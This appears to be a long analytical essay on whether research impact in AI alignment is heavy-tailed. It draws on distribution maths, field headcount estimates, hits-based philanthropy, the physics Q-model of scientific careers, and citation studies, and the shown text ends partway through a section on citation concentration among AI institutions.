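# Heavy-tailed research impact and career choice in AI safety

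## What does it mean for research impact to be heavy-tailed?

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. It is one part of AI safety, the wider field that works to prevent serious harm from AI, which also includes evaluation (testing what systems can do and tend to do), security and governance. Research impact is heavy-tailed when a small share of the people or projects in a field accounts for a large share of what the field achieves. If alignment research is like that, the choice of what to work on, and whether to enter at all, could matter far more than in most jobs. People apply "heavy-tailed" to very different situations, so this section first establishes how much concentration the term implies.

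The field is small, though its exact size is unknown. McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, estimated that it had about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and about 500 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. McAleese listed organisations and made an intuitive guess for each, based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published output. On this data, the technical headcount has grown by roughly 21% a year. At that rate, it would be above 700 in 2026.

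Parmy Olson published a newer but narrower count in March 2026, in a Bloomberg column that ran in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* The business intelligence firm Glass.ai searched public sources for her and found 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. It counted 119 at Anthropic, compared with McAleese's 40. Much of the gap probably comes from different definitions of safety staff, since Glass.ai included bug bounty participants, fellows on temporary contracts and people who protect users' mental health. Three of the companies still objected that the numbers were too low, but didn't provide their own.

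The number working on alignment in a strict sense is smaller. Nguyen and Barnett wrote *PSA* to correct the assumption that a large fraction of the safety community works directly on aligning superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people. They accept that much of the other work contributes to that goal indirectly. The arithmetic below assumes a field of 600 people. Changing that total would change the headcounts but not the percentages.

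### Measuring a tail by its top share

By the usual mathematical definition, a tail is heavy if it thins out more slowly than the tail of an exponential distribution. In *How much does performance differ between people?*, a literature review covering ordinary jobs, science, business and the arts, Daniel and Todd (2021) advise against using this yes-or-no definition in practice. They instead measure how heavy a tail is by the top share, the fraction of the total held by a top group, such as the top 10% or 1%. If all 600 people in a field contributed equally, any six of them would account for 1% of the total. The further the top six's share is above 1%, the heavier the tail.

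Two families of distribution do most of the work in this literature. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve, which tends to happen when many independent factors multiply together. The parameter sigma (σ) is the spread of that curve. A researcher one standard deviation above the middle produces 1.6 times as much as the median researcher if σ is 0.5, and 4.5 times as much if σ is 1.5. The top fraction q of people holds a share of

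Φ(σ − z)

where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution (the fraction of a standard bell curve below a given point) and z is its (1 − q) quantile, the point that only a fraction q of the curve exceeds. For the top 1%, z is 2.33. To see where the formula comes from, weight each researcher by output instead of counting heads. The bell curve keeps its shape but slides σ standard deviations to the right, and the top share is whatever part of the shifted curve lies beyond the original cut-off. With σ at 0.5 this gives Φ(−1.83), or 3.4%. With σ at 1.5 it gives Φ(−0.83), or about 20%.

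In a power law, the fraction of people above a given size falls as a fixed power of that size, with exponent alpha (α). Doubling the size divides the number of people above it by 2^α, so a smaller α means a heavier tail. Here the top fraction q holds

q^(1 − 1/α)

as long as α is above 1 (otherwise the average is infinite). The cut-off for the top fraction q sits q^(−1/α) times above the minimum, and in a power law the average above any cut-off is the same multiple of that cut-off. So the top group's average is q^(−1/α) times the overall average, and multiplying by the group's size, q, gives its share. For the top 1% at α = 1.5, that is 0.01^(1/3), or 21.5%.

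| Distribution of output | Share of the top 1% (6 of 600) | Share of the top 10% (60 of 600) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone equal | 1% | 10% |
| Lognormal, σ = 0.5 | 3.4% | 22% |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 9.2% | 39% |
| Lognormal, σ = 1.5 | 20% | 59% |
| Lognormal, σ = 2 | 37% | 76% |
| Power law, α = 3 | 4.6% | 22% |
| Power law, α = 2 | 10% | 32% |
| Power law, α = 1.5 | 21.5% | 46% |
| Power law, α = 1.2 | 46% | 68% |

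(These are shares for a very large population. Any actual field of 600 would scatter around them, and more widely the heavier the tail.)

Every row except the first is heavy-tailed by the mathematical definition, but the rows represent quite different fields. At σ = 0.5, the best six researchers achieve as much as 20 average ones, and the median researcher is only 12% below the average. Such a field looks much like an ordinary profession. At σ = 1.5, the best six match about 120 average researchers, and the median researcher achieves a third of the average.

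So calling a distribution heavy-tailed leaves open how much of the total comes from the top. Daniel and Todd make the same point with real data. In a normal distribution, which is light-tailed, fitted to output in jobs such as cook, the top 1% account for 3.7% of the total. That is slightly more than in the heavy-tailed lognormal with σ = 0.5. At the other extreme, the top 1% of companies funded by the start-up investor Y Combinator account for more than 80% of the combined market value. Someone who says that alignment research is heavy-tailed could mean that the top 1% account for any share between these two.

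The shares in the table are also hard to estimate from data. The lognormal with σ = 1.5 and the power law with α = 1.5 give nearly the same share for the top 1%, but for the top 0.1% the lognormal gives 5.6% and the power law 10%. It is usually impossible to tell the two families apart from a sample. Daniel and Todd cite a re-analysis of 24 data sets in which earlier papers had reported power laws. In only one did a power law fit clearly better than every other heavy-tailed curve. Even when the family is known, small differences in the exponent change the shares a lot. Two standard software packages, run on the same data about authors' weeks on the New York Times bestseller list, gave α of 1.08 and 1.20, which imply that the top 1% of authors hold 71% and 46% of the total, respectively. Alignment research has fewer people and a much shorter history than that list, and no measure of impact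 as clear as weeks on it.

How heavy-tailed research impact looks also depends on the measure. Among scientists with long careers, citations are more concentrated than papers. Film ratings on a scale of 1 to 10 can't be heavy-tailed, because no film can score a thousand times more than another, but box office takings can be. If experts scored alignment papers out of ten, those scores couldn't be heavy-tailed either. Comparisons also need to keep the population fixed. A share of the output of established researchers is a different quantity from a share of the output of everyone who ever tried the field, and selected groups often show heavier tails than the wider groups they come from. Top shares only make sense for quantities that can't go below zero, which limits their use for research that could do harm.

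### Hindsight, projects and variance

The distribution of research impact can be measured after the work is done (ex post) or predicted beforehand (ex ante). Career decisions have to rest on the ex ante distribution, but nearly all the striking statistics are ex post. In a lottery, winnings are extremely heavy-tailed ex post, but every ticket has the same expected winnings ex ante. Research is presumably more predictable than a lottery, but not perfectly predictable. Suppose that output is lognormal with σ = 1.5, so that in hindsight the best 1% of researchers produce 20% of the total. If the available evidence about people (track records, test scores, interviews) accounts for half of the variance in the logarithm of output, predicted output has σ of about 1.06, and the 1% of people with the best predictions would produce around 10% of the total. If the evidence accounts for a quarter of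 the variance, they would produce just under 6%, and if it accounts for none, 1%.

A few papers or methods might supply most of a field's progress without any researcher being much better than the others. Suppose 600 equally able researchers each complete ten projects, and the value of every project is an independent draw from a lognormal distribution with σ = 1.5. The top 1% of projects hold 20% of the total value, but the top 1% of people hold only between 6 and 7%, because good and bad luck partly cancel over ten draws. Even that concentration is entirely due to chance. Teamwork makes it harder still to infer the value of individuals from the value of projects, since a very valuable project with thirty contributors doesn't imply thirty very valuable people. If projects vary in value but researchers are equally able, a newcomer should think hard about what to work on and rather little about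 whether they are exceptional.

High variance is different again. Daniel and Todd point out that neither high variance nor a heavy tail implies the other. Imagine a kind of project that yields nothing half the time and two units of value the other half. Its standard deviation is as large as its mean, which makes it a risky thing to work on, yet the best 1% of such projects hold just 2% of the value, because no success is bigger than any other. The lognormal with σ = 0.5 has about half as much spread relative to its mean, and a higher top share. What a heavy tail adds is that successes themselves differ enormously in size, so that the next record may dwarf the last one. Daniel and Todd illustrate this with people walking into a room. Whoever becomes the tallest person there will usually beat the previous tallest by a centimetre or two, but the first billionaire to walk in may well own more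 than everyone else in the room combined. The average of past results is therefore a poor guide when tails are heavy, and usually too low, since most samples don't contain the rare case that would have pulled it up. A decade of alignment research might simply not include its billionaire yet. (It might also be that there isn't one to come. The record so far can't distinguish these very well.)

### Hits-based giving

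Philanthropists have tried to act on heavy tails through hits-based giving, in which they accept many failures because they expect a few successes to supply much of the impact. Holden Karnofsky committed the Open Philanthropy Project to this approach in 2016, including grants with a 90% chance of achieving nothing. The foundation, a major funder of AI safety, is now called Coefficient Giving.

Coefficient Giving's current statement of the policy, *Hits-Based Giving*, starts from expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. By this measure, a $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths is exactly as good as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of preventing none. The foundation therefore states that it has no inherent preference for low-risk or high-risk work. In practice, it sees a reason to lean towards the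 safer option, because its staff suspect that their models and intuitions are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and failed bets have downsides of their own. The case for long shots thus depends on reasons to think that risky opportunities have higher expected value than safe ones, and Coefficient Giving offers four.

One reason is that ideas with strong evidence and wide appeal have probably found funding already, so the best remaining opportunities will tend to look strange or uncertain. This seems right, although other funders may also have turned an idea down because it was bad. A related reason is that foundations have a comparative advantage in backing unproven ideas. They can do so for decades, whereas governments answer to voters and companies to shareholders. Neither argument depends on impact being heavy-tailed, and the second is specific to foundations. It applies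 to a researcher only if they have similar freedom, which someone with a salary to earn and a supervisor to satisfy may not.

The third reason is an analogy with venture capital, where a few enormous successes produce most of the returns. Hurford, in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, was sympathetic but doubted how far the analogy goes. Stories of successful venture investors may reflect survivorship bias, since investors who made similar bets and lost are less likely to tell theirs. Venture firms may also research their investments more thoroughly than they appear to, and incentives in the non-profit world are worse. Hurford's more basic worry was that a funder who can't pick winners ends up giving more or less at random and can expect roughly the average result in the area, which may well be worse than the best proven charity. If the tail is heavy only ex post, each rare success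 raises the average a little, but the funder has no way to beat that average.

Then there is history. Coefficient Giving's examples are striking:

- The Rockefeller Foundation paid for agricultural research that set off the Green Revolution, which commonly gets credit for saving about a billion people from starvation.
- Katharine McCormick funded the contraceptive research that led to the birth control pill, at a time when the medical establishment largely avoided it.
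- The March of Dimes backed Jonas Salk's work on a polio vaccine despite scientific scepticism.

Coefficient Giving argues that a portfolio with one such success and many failures would still have done a great deal of good per dollar. That is probably true up to some number of failures. But these three cases came out of a search for highly impactful giving, so each is on the list because it succeeded. They show that enormous hits happen, but not how often, because there is no count of the attempts. The argument depends on that rate. If a hit does 100 times as much good per dollar as the reliable alternative, long shots do better on average only if more than one in 100 succeeds.

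Hurford proposed to do the counting. One version would have added up the good done by the largest hits of the ten biggest foundations of 1975 to 2000, then divided it by everything those foundations had spent. Hurford would have considered hits-based giving convincingly supported if the result merely matched GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households. A later design would have compared five funders that looked for hits with five that relied on evidence, by having judges rank 40 grants without knowing who had made them. A volunteer took on the project for $2,000. In August 2017 Hurford reported that it wasn't feasible in that form, because most of the big foundations had no public digital records of their grants, and the existing records typically began after 2000.

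Coefficient Giving has since described some of its own results, which are better evidence than historical anecdotes because they include failures. It lists among its hits early support for David Baker's laboratory, whose AI-driven protein design contributed to a Nobel Prize in 2024, and for campaigns that won cage-free pledges from more than 2,700 companies. Its disappointments include gene-drive technology against malaria, which has advanced scientifically but hasn't yet saved lives, and advocacy for pandemic preparedness funding that legislators mostly didn't authorise. It doesn't report the number of hits and misses or estimate how much of the total impact came from the hits.

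According to Hurford's proposal, the cage-free campaigns had by then received about $7.2 million, or 12.5% of what the foundation had given outside the top charities of GiveWell, a charity evaluator. If every other grant in that group had achieved nothing, the campaigns would have needed to be eight times as cost-effective as the proven alternative for the whole portfolio to break even. That is demanding but not absurd, and it's a much lower multiple than the Green Revolution might suggest. I think hits-based giving is a reasonable policy, based on this evidence, but its success rate hasn't been measured.

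The same reasoning suggests that if a few people and projects supply most of the progress in alignment, individuals should try to be among those people or work on those projects. Whether this is good advice depends on how concentrated alignment progress really is, since a top share of 3.4% would hardly justify rearranging a career. It also depends on whether the results would have come without the people who get the credit, and on whether a newcomer can tell in advance, at least roughly, which people and projects will matter. A foundation can spread its money over hundreds of grants and rely on their average impact, but a researcher has only one career, and in a field with σ = 1.5, 77% of researchers end up below the average.

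## How concentrated is achievement in science, and how much of it is luck?

Academic science has more than a century of publication and citation records. Alignment research has nothing comparable, so these records are the best available guide to how concentrated achievement in a research field tends to be. Researchers can also use them to estimate how much of a scientist's success persists from paper to paper.

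Daniel and Todd collected top shares from many fields, and this selection runs from the most concentrated to the least.

| Population and measure | Share of the top 1% | Share of the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Equity in companies funded by Y Combinator | over 80% | not given |
| Citations to papers in the journal *Nature*, authors with roughly above-average totals | 26% | 51% |
| World income, 2005 | 21% | 60% |
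| Papers in *Nature*, authors with at least the equivalent of one solo paper | 14% | 38% |
| Career citations, physicists with long careers | 7.2% | 34% |
| Career papers, the same physicists | 4.0% | 24% |
| Output in medium-complexity jobs, such as cook | 3.7% | 31% |
| Output in low-complexity jobs, such as mail carrier | 3.0% | 27% |

The scientific figures run from 4% to 26%, well below those for start-ups. *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), Todd's summary of the review, published by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, opens with a common claim that the top 10% of scientists get five times as many citations as the other 90%. Per head, this is about right for the physicists in the table, since the top 10% get 34% of the citations and the other 90% share 66%. Todd thinks such differences matter a lot and that people often oversell them.

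The two figures for ordinary jobs are probably about double what they should be. If the top 1% of cooks produced 3.7% of the output, they would average 3.7 times the mean. But according to the same review, only one such worker in 10,000 produces more than 2.2 times the median. Daniel and Todd also give the standard deviation of output in these jobs as 32% of the mean. In a normal distribution with that spread, the top 1% would produce 1.8% of the output, and the same calculation for mail carriers gives 1.5%. The 3.7% figure makes cooking look almost as concentrated as writing papers, but with the lower figure, paper-writing is about twice as concentrated as cooking, as is a lognormal distribution with σ of only 0.5.

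### Which scientists, and which measure?

The 26% and the 4% are reasonable descriptions of different things, so someone could quote the first to argue that a few stars dominate science, or the second to deny it.

Part of the gap comes from the choice of measure. Among the *Nature* authors, the top 1% account for 14% of papers but 26% of citations, and among the physicists, 4.0% of papers but 7.2% of citations. The *Nature* comparison is rougher because the two groups aren't quite the same people. A paper count gives a forgotten paper the same weight as a famous one, while a citation count reflects differences in both how many papers people write and how much attention each paper gets, and these multiply.

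The rest comes from which people are counted. The *Nature* figures come from power laws fitted to people who had already done well in one of the most selective journals in science. The physicists were included only if they had published steadily for decades. Daniel and Todd use wealth to show how much this matters. The richest 20% of American billionaires hold about 88% of billionaires' wealth, but at most around 30% of the wealth of all Americans.

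Leaving out people with short careers can also make a field look more equal than it is. Suppose that for every physicist in the sample, there was another who left early and collected almost no citations. The top 1% of this larger group would be the top 2% of the original group, and they would hold nearly 12% of the citations instead of 7.2%. The larger group is more relevant to a student deciding whether to enter a field, since they might be one of the people who leave, while the smaller group is more relevant to a research director choosing among established scientists.

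### The Q model

The physics figures come from Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*. They started with 236,884 physicists who had published in the Physical Review journals between 1893 and 2010. They kept the 2,887 (about 1.2%) whose careers spanned at least 20 years, with at least ten papers and at least one every five years. They measured each paper's impact by the citations it had received ten years after publication.

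They first found that a scientist's most-cited paper is equally likely to be any paper in their career, from the first to the last. Physicists tend to publish their best-known work in the first 20 years, but only because of how many papers they write at each stage. When the researchers shuffled the citation counts within each career, the timing of the most-cited paper looked the same.

This doesn't mean that success is pure chance. They tested that possibility with a null model in which every paper by every physicist gets its citations from the same distribution, and people differ only in how many papers they write. Under this model, two physicists with 100 papers each should have similar citation records, but the real records were very different. Physicists whose other papers did well also had much more successful best papers, which the model couldn't reproduce.

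So Sinatra and colleagues added one number for each person, the ability factor Q:

citations of a paper = Q × p

Here p is luck, drawn anew for each paper from the same distribution for everyone. Q is fixed for each scientist and is estimated by averaging the logarithm of citations across all of a person's papers, subtracting the field's average log p, and undoing the logarithm. Because the average is of logarithms, a single enormous hit barely changes the estimate. Three physicists with about 100 papers each had Q values of 9.99, 3.31 and 1.49, so a project that would get ten citations for the third would get about 67 for the first.

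The third quantity is N, the number of papers a person writes. Sinatra and colleagues assumed that all three are lognormal and estimated their spreads from the data. The table's last column comes from the formula Φ(σ − 2.33).

| Factor | Variance of the logarithm | σ | Effect of being one standard deviation above the median | Share of the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luck on a single paper (p) | 0.93 | 0.96 | × 2.6 | 8.7% |
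| Number of papers (N) | 0.33 | 0.57 | × 1.8 | 4.0% |
| Ability factor (Q) | 0.21 | 0.46 | × 1.6 | 3.1% |

Luck varies much more than Q. For a single paper, the variances of the logarithms of luck and Q add up to 1.14, and luck accounts for 0.93 of that, or 82%. If two of these physicists each publish one paper, the difference in citations is very weak evidence of which of them has the higher Q.

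In *Success and luck in creative careers*, Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra (2019) ran the same decomposition on 28 fields in film, music, books and science. Luck accounted for slightly more than half of the variance in every field, including 52% in theoretical computer science and 55.5% in space science and astronomy. These figures are probably lower than the 82% for physicists because the samples were broader. Physicists who have all survived 20 years of selection will differ less in Q than scientists in general, so luck will account for a larger share of the variance among them. For a field that includes newcomers, a little over half seems a better guess than 82%.

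In this model, "luck" covers everything that varies between papers by the same person, including the choice of project, effort, co-authors and timing. A physicist who picks one unusually good problem counts as lucky, but if they consistently pick better problems than their colleagues, this shows up in Q. Researchers can therefore have control over their choice of project even when the luck term is large, which means only that the people in the data didn't choose well consistently enough for the difference to persist.

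### Why luck averages out

The median physicist in the model writes about 28 papers, each with its own draw of p, so good and bad luck largely cancel. On the logarithmic scale, luck contributes a variance of 0.93 for one paper but only about 0.05 for a total over 28 papers. If all the physicists had the same Q and wrote 28 papers each, luck alone would give the top 1% just under 2% of career citations.

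Luck hardly affects how concentrated citations are over a whole career, even though it is the main influence on how many each paper gets. Without luck, the variance of the logarithm is 0.72, with 0.21 from Q, 0.33 from N and 0.18 from their positive correlation (twice their covariance of 0.09). This makes σ about 0.85 and gives the top 1% a share of 7.0%. Daniel and Todd's simulation of the model, which includes luck, gives 7.2%.

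This depends on having a long record. Luck and Q contribute about equally to a person's total at seven papers, and luck contributes more when there are fewer. Many people in a young field have published fewer than seven, which is one reason individuals are hard to predict from early records.

Differences in total citations between scientists seem to depend at least as much on how many papers they write as on the quality of each paper. In the model, doubling either Q or the number of papers doubles a person's expected total, and the number of papers has the larger fitted variance. These variances don't support Daniel and Todd's conclusion from the model that total citations differ mainly because of Q.

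For a scientist's single best paper, however, Q matters much more, because writing more papers only gives more draws from the same distribution. According to Sinatra and colleagues, a physicist with a Q of 1.2 needs at least 100 papers before the best can be expected to reach 30 citations, while one with a Q of 10 and the same number of papers can expect a best paper with 250. Doubling output would add about seven citations to the low-Q physicist's best paper and more than 50 to the other's. A researcher can largely make up for a low Q by publishing more if progress in a field comes from many useful papers accumulating, but not if it comes from a few outstanding results.

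Q appears to be fairly stable. Sinatra and colleagues studied 823 physicists with at least 50 papers, comparing the Q calculated from the first half of each person's papers with the Q from the second half. For 95% of them, the difference was no larger than chance would produce. Later work found hot streaks, which means that the draws aren't fully independent. We also can't tell from the model what Q is. In *New study*, a Northeastern University article about the research, Sinatra said that Q measures how the scientific community perceives a scientist's output, not the scientist's quality, and that it could reflect their institution, location or gender.

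### Where heavy tails come from

Research results are heavy-tailed, even though scores on ability tests aren't. Modest differences between people can lead to large differences in results in several known ways, and these have different implications for how much the leading people matter.

The simplest explanation is multiplication. Daniel and Todd cite the physicist William Shockley, who suggested in 1957 that publishing a paper depends on the product of eight abilities, such as finding a good problem, recognising a worthwhile result, knowing when to stop and write it up, and profiting from criticism. Someone who is 50% better than a colleague at all eight would be 1.5^8, or about 26, times as productive. Few people are that much better at everything. But suppose the abilities are independent and each has a σ of only 0.2, so that one standard deviation raises an ability by about 22%. The product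 then has a σ of 0.57, which happens to be the spread that Sinatra and colleagues found in the number of papers.

Output is much more concentrated if the abilities are correlated, and people who do well on one cognitive task do tend to do well on others. If the eight abilities have correlations of 0.3 with each other, σ rises from 0.57 to 1.0, and the top 1%'s share of output rises from 4% to 9%. Multiplying just two factors, such as talent and effort, produces little concentration. If both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 15% of the mean, the top 1% produce 1.6% of the total, far less than in a field dominated by stars.

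Shockley called his account speculative, and the evidence for multiplication is mixed. Daniel and Todd note that psychologists have debated whether the effects of traits such as intelligence and personality add up or multiply in ordinary jobs. A re-analysis of four data sets and a more recent meta-analysis both favoured addition, which would usually produce thin tails. Research may well be different, but nobody seems to have settled this with data on researchers.

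A related mechanism applies when every step of a task has to succeed. The economist Michael Kremer called this the O-ring theory in 1993, after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. If a research project has ten steps and failure at any one ruins it, someone who gets each step right 95% of the time completes 60% of their projects, while someone who does so 80% of the time completes only 11%. A difference that would be hard to notice in any one step leads to more than five times as many finished projects. Nobody can complete more than 100% of their projects, however, so this explains large gaps between good and mediocre researchers better than it explains extreme outliers. Kremer also showed that under these conditions the most reliable people end up working together, because an unreliable member reduces a strong team's output more than a weak team's. This makes a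 strong team's output look like the work of exceptional individuals, even though each of them would have achieved much less elsewhere.

The third mechanism is cumulative advantage, where success leads to more success. The sociologist Robert Merton called it the Matthew effect in 1968. A well-known paper gets more readers, who cite it and make it better known, and a scientist with an early hit finds it easier to get grants, students and invitations. A small or even accidental lead can therefore grow into an enormous one, and credit becomes much more unequal than contributions, whereas under multiplication or the O-ring theory the people at the top really do produce more.

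### Music Lab

Historical data make it difficult to tell how much cumulative advantage matters, because history happens only once. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts got around this by running the same artificial market several times. Their website, Music Lab, let 14,341 people listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked.

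Some visitors, chosen at random, were in an independent group and saw only the names of the bands and songs. Everyone else entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every world started with the same songs and no downloads. If success depended only on the quality of the songs, the same ones should have been the most downloaded in all eight worlds.

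In all eight worlds, the popular songs were more popular and the unpopular ones less popular than in the independent group. The most popular songs also differed between worlds. "Lockdown" by 52metro ranked 26th out of 48 in the independent group, first in one world and 40th in another. In a second version of the experiment, the website ranked the songs by downloads instead of showing them in random order. This made the social signal stronger, and both the inequality and the unpredictability increased.

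Quality still had some influence. The best songs, judged by the independent group's choices, rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well. But results otherwise varied widely, and a song in the top five for quality had only about an even chance of finishing in the top five for downloads.

The song-download experiment is good evidence that social influence can produce large and arbitrary inequalities on its own, but it doesn't show how much of the inequality in science social influence explains. Downloading a free song takes a few minutes and has no consequences if the song is bad, whereas a scientist who builds on a false result can lose a year. That should make scientists rely more on their own judgement than people choosing songs do. However, there are far more papers than anyone can read, and most scientists find them through search rankings, reference lists and colleagues, all of which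 favour work that is already popular.

### Could citations just be copies of other citations?

Mikhail Simkin and Vwani Roychowdhury argued in 2003 that luck explains nearly all of the concentration in citations. They noticed that misprints in references spread from paper to paper, which happens when people copy a reference without looking at the original. They estimated from the pattern of repeated misprints that only about 20% of the people who cite a paper have read it.

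They then built a model in which all papers are equally good. A scientist writing a paper picks three earlier papers at random, cites them, and copies a quarter of the references in each. Eventually the average paper has 12 references, nine of them copied. A paper that appears in many reference lists is more likely to be copied into new ones, so a lead gained early by chance grows. The model's distribution of citations closely matched the real one, including the handful of papers with hundreds of citations. They concluded that a paper can become famous without its author being a genius.

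This shows that a heavy-tailed distribution of citations isn't evidence of a heavy-tailed distribution of quality. But it's a model of papers, and since every new paper starts with no citations, it doesn't predict that the same people will keep writing the successful ones. If copying alone explained citation counts, physicists' careers would look like the null model that Sinatra and colleagues rejected.

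Differences in Q don't seem to come mainly from a growing reputation, because Q would then rise over the course of a successful career, and on average it doesn't. The copying model could plausibly extend to names, with scientists reading and citing a paper because its author is already famous, which would give some people an advantage on each new paper. An advantage that people have from the beginning, such as a doctorate from a leading department, could also explain part of Q. There is some evidence from before anyone has a scientific reputation, since scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, are correlated with later citations.

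On this evidence, it is probably true that persistent differences between scientists are real but moderate (a factor of about three in Q between the top 1% and the median), and that social processes exaggerate them by an unknown amount.

### Lognormal or power law?

People who write about star performers often claim that performance follows a power law instead of a bell curve. O'Boyle and Aguinis made the most influential version of this claim in 2012, based on 198 samples totalling 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. If they are right, organisations should expect a few people to dominate almost everywhere.

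Spain, Credé and colleagues (2017), in *Is individual job performance distributed according to a power law?*, replied that the conclusion doesn't follow, because O'Boyle and Aguinis had compared a power law with a normal distribution. When data are strongly skewed, almost any skewed curve will fit better than a normal one, so the comparison doesn't show that a power law is the right curve. A lognormal would also fit better than a normal distribution, and its tail is much thinner than a power law's.

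Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014), in *On the Distribution of Job Performance*, had raised a different objection, that the extreme skew came from the measures. Award counts, for example, are skewed because most people have none. Daniel and Todd list some of the paper's counterexamples, measures that aren't heavy-tailed, such as the time call-centre workers take per call and the points basketball players score per minute on court. They also doubt the paper's statistics, which tested the normal distribution only against an exponential one. The objection about measures seems right for call centres but is less convincing for research, where the rare and very large results may be exactly what someone wants to measure.

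Aguinis later revised the claim. *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal* (Joo, Aguinis and Bradley, 2017) compared seven types of distribution on 229 samples covering about 625,000 people. In 75% of the samples, the best fit was a distribution whose tail eventually falls off exponentially, which makes it thinner than any power law's. In a pure exponential distribution, the top 1% account for 5.6% of the total.

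The re-analysis of 24 supposed power laws that Daniel and Todd cite supports the same conclusion. One of its co-authors, quoted in Language Log's *One law to rule them all?*, said that the only clear power law among them was the frequency of words, which has nothing to do with performance. Power laws and lognormals are hard to tell apart because nearly the same process can generate either, as Michael Mitzenmacher's survey *A Brief History of Generative Models for Power Law* describes. If a quantity grows by a random percentage each year, its distribution tends towards a lognormal. If the quantity also can't fall below a certain level, the distribution can become a power law.

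The most recent evidence favours the lognormal. Zhukov, Tsiamyrtzis and Pavlidis (2026), in *On the nature of human performance in competitive endeavors*, studied research grants to 524 American biologists and 1,323 computer scientists, the medals of Olympic swimmers and fencers, and the victories of German fighter pilots in the Second World War. They fitted a lognormal, a power law and a geometric distribution to the upper tail of each group. The geometric distribution has a thinner tail and would arise if successes were independent, so that one did not make the next more likely. The lognormal fit best in all five groups.

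This is weaker support than it sounds, because the method favored the lognormal. Zhukov and colleagues started each tail at the point where the lognormal described as many people as possible, then compared the three curves from there. Even so, when they split the data by period, the power law fit better for American swimmers after 1980, mostly because of a few athletes such as Michael Phelps.

One exception was the cohort of biologists who won their first grants between 1996 and 2000, when the budget of the US National Institutes of Health roughly doubled. For them, the thin geometric tail fitted slightly better than the lognormal, but in the following years the lognormal fitted better again. Zhukov and colleagues interpret this as the effect of easier access to funding. This is only one cohort, and both curves fitted it acceptably, but the result suggests that the concentration of success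 depends partly on how a field distributes resources, not only on talent.

The choice between a lognormal and a power law matters little in practice for a field of 600 people, because the two curves differ mainly in the top 0.1%, which is less than one person. It matters more for whether someone could eventually appear who outdoes everyone so far by a factor of ten. Under the lognormal that fits the physicists, the top scientist in 10,000 has 25 times as many citations as the median scientist. Under the power law fitted to citations in *Nature*, the figure is 400 times, though for a more selected group.

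### What citations miss

These figures for science measure attention from other scientists, which is not the same as progress. A researcher who finds a mistake in a colleague's draft, trains good students or maintains software that everyone relies on may get no citations for it. Fundamental ideas can also become so familiar that people stop citing them. Widely used methods, however, are cited often. When *Nature* published a list of the hundred most-cited papers in 2014, a 1951 paper on measuring protein was first, with more than 300,000 citations, and the discovery of the double helix wasn't on it.

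Citation counts also can't go below zero. A paper that misleads a field for a decade may collect hundreds of citations from the people it misled and from those who later refute it. Each co-author also usually gets full credit. Sinatra and colleagues repeated their analysis with credit divided between co-authors, and their model still worked with slightly different parameters, but no formula can identify who had the crucial idea.

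A less obvious problem is that top shares equate citations with value. The top 1% of physicists receive 7.2% of citations, but this equals their share of scientific progress only if twice as many citations mean twice as much progress. They may mean less, because people cite the best-known of several similar papers and ignore the rest. If the value of a career grew with the square root of its citations, the top 1% would account for 2.9% of the total. Citations might also understate the differences, since a result that opens up a new field can be worth far more than ten times as much as a competent paper with a tenth of the citations. If value grew with the square of citations, the same physicists would account for 27%.

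## Do a few researchers and projects account for most alignment progress?

Alignment researchers have no agreed unit of progress, which makes their field even harder to study than physics. The ideal measure would be how much each piece of research reduced the chance that advanced AI systems pursue goals nobody intended. But experts disagree widely about that chance, and nobody can rerun history without a particular paper to see what changes. Some also doubt that the field has made much progress on systems more capable than people. If they are right and total progress is close to zero, asking what share came from the top 1% makes little sense.

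We only have evidence about things that should be related to progress. Papers, citations and co-authorships show who gets attention. AI companies' publications about their models show which methods they use. People who know the field have opinions about who advanced it. Any of these could be concentrated on a few researchers or projects even if the others aren't.

Looking at who did the successful work can help show whether any concentration is in people or only in projects. If ability matters a lot, the same researchers should succeed repeatedly on separate projects, whereas if luck with projects matters more, the successes should mostly come from different researchers.

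### Papers and citations

The size of the AI safety literature depends heavily on how it is defined. In *Still a drop in the bucket*, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University used a deliberately broad definition and counted about 45,000 articles related to AI safety from 2018 to 2023. These articles averaged 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general. The average doesn't show how concentrated the citations are. It would be 28 if every article had 28 citations, and also if one in a hundred had 2,800 and the rest had none.

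A narrower count gives a far smaller field. In 2026, researchers used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at the main machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS), based on their titles and abstracts. It labeled 2,328 of them (4.2%) as AI safety. The annual share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

Nobody seems to have published the share of citations that goes to the top 10% of alignment researchers, which would be the most useful figure for this question. The closest substitute is a calculation for institutions. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five AI companies with six American universities, using papers from January 2020 to March 2025. It split the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so a company with two of a paper's four authors got half of its citations. For generative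 AI research as a whole, the companies wrote 30% of the papers and received 60% of the citations. Google DeepMind, one of the 11 institutions (9%), received 69,453 of the 198,703 citations (35%).

That is close to the 34% held by the top 10% of physicists, but the similarity doesn't mean much because institutions differ greatly in size. A large organisation can dominate a field even if none of its members are exceptional.

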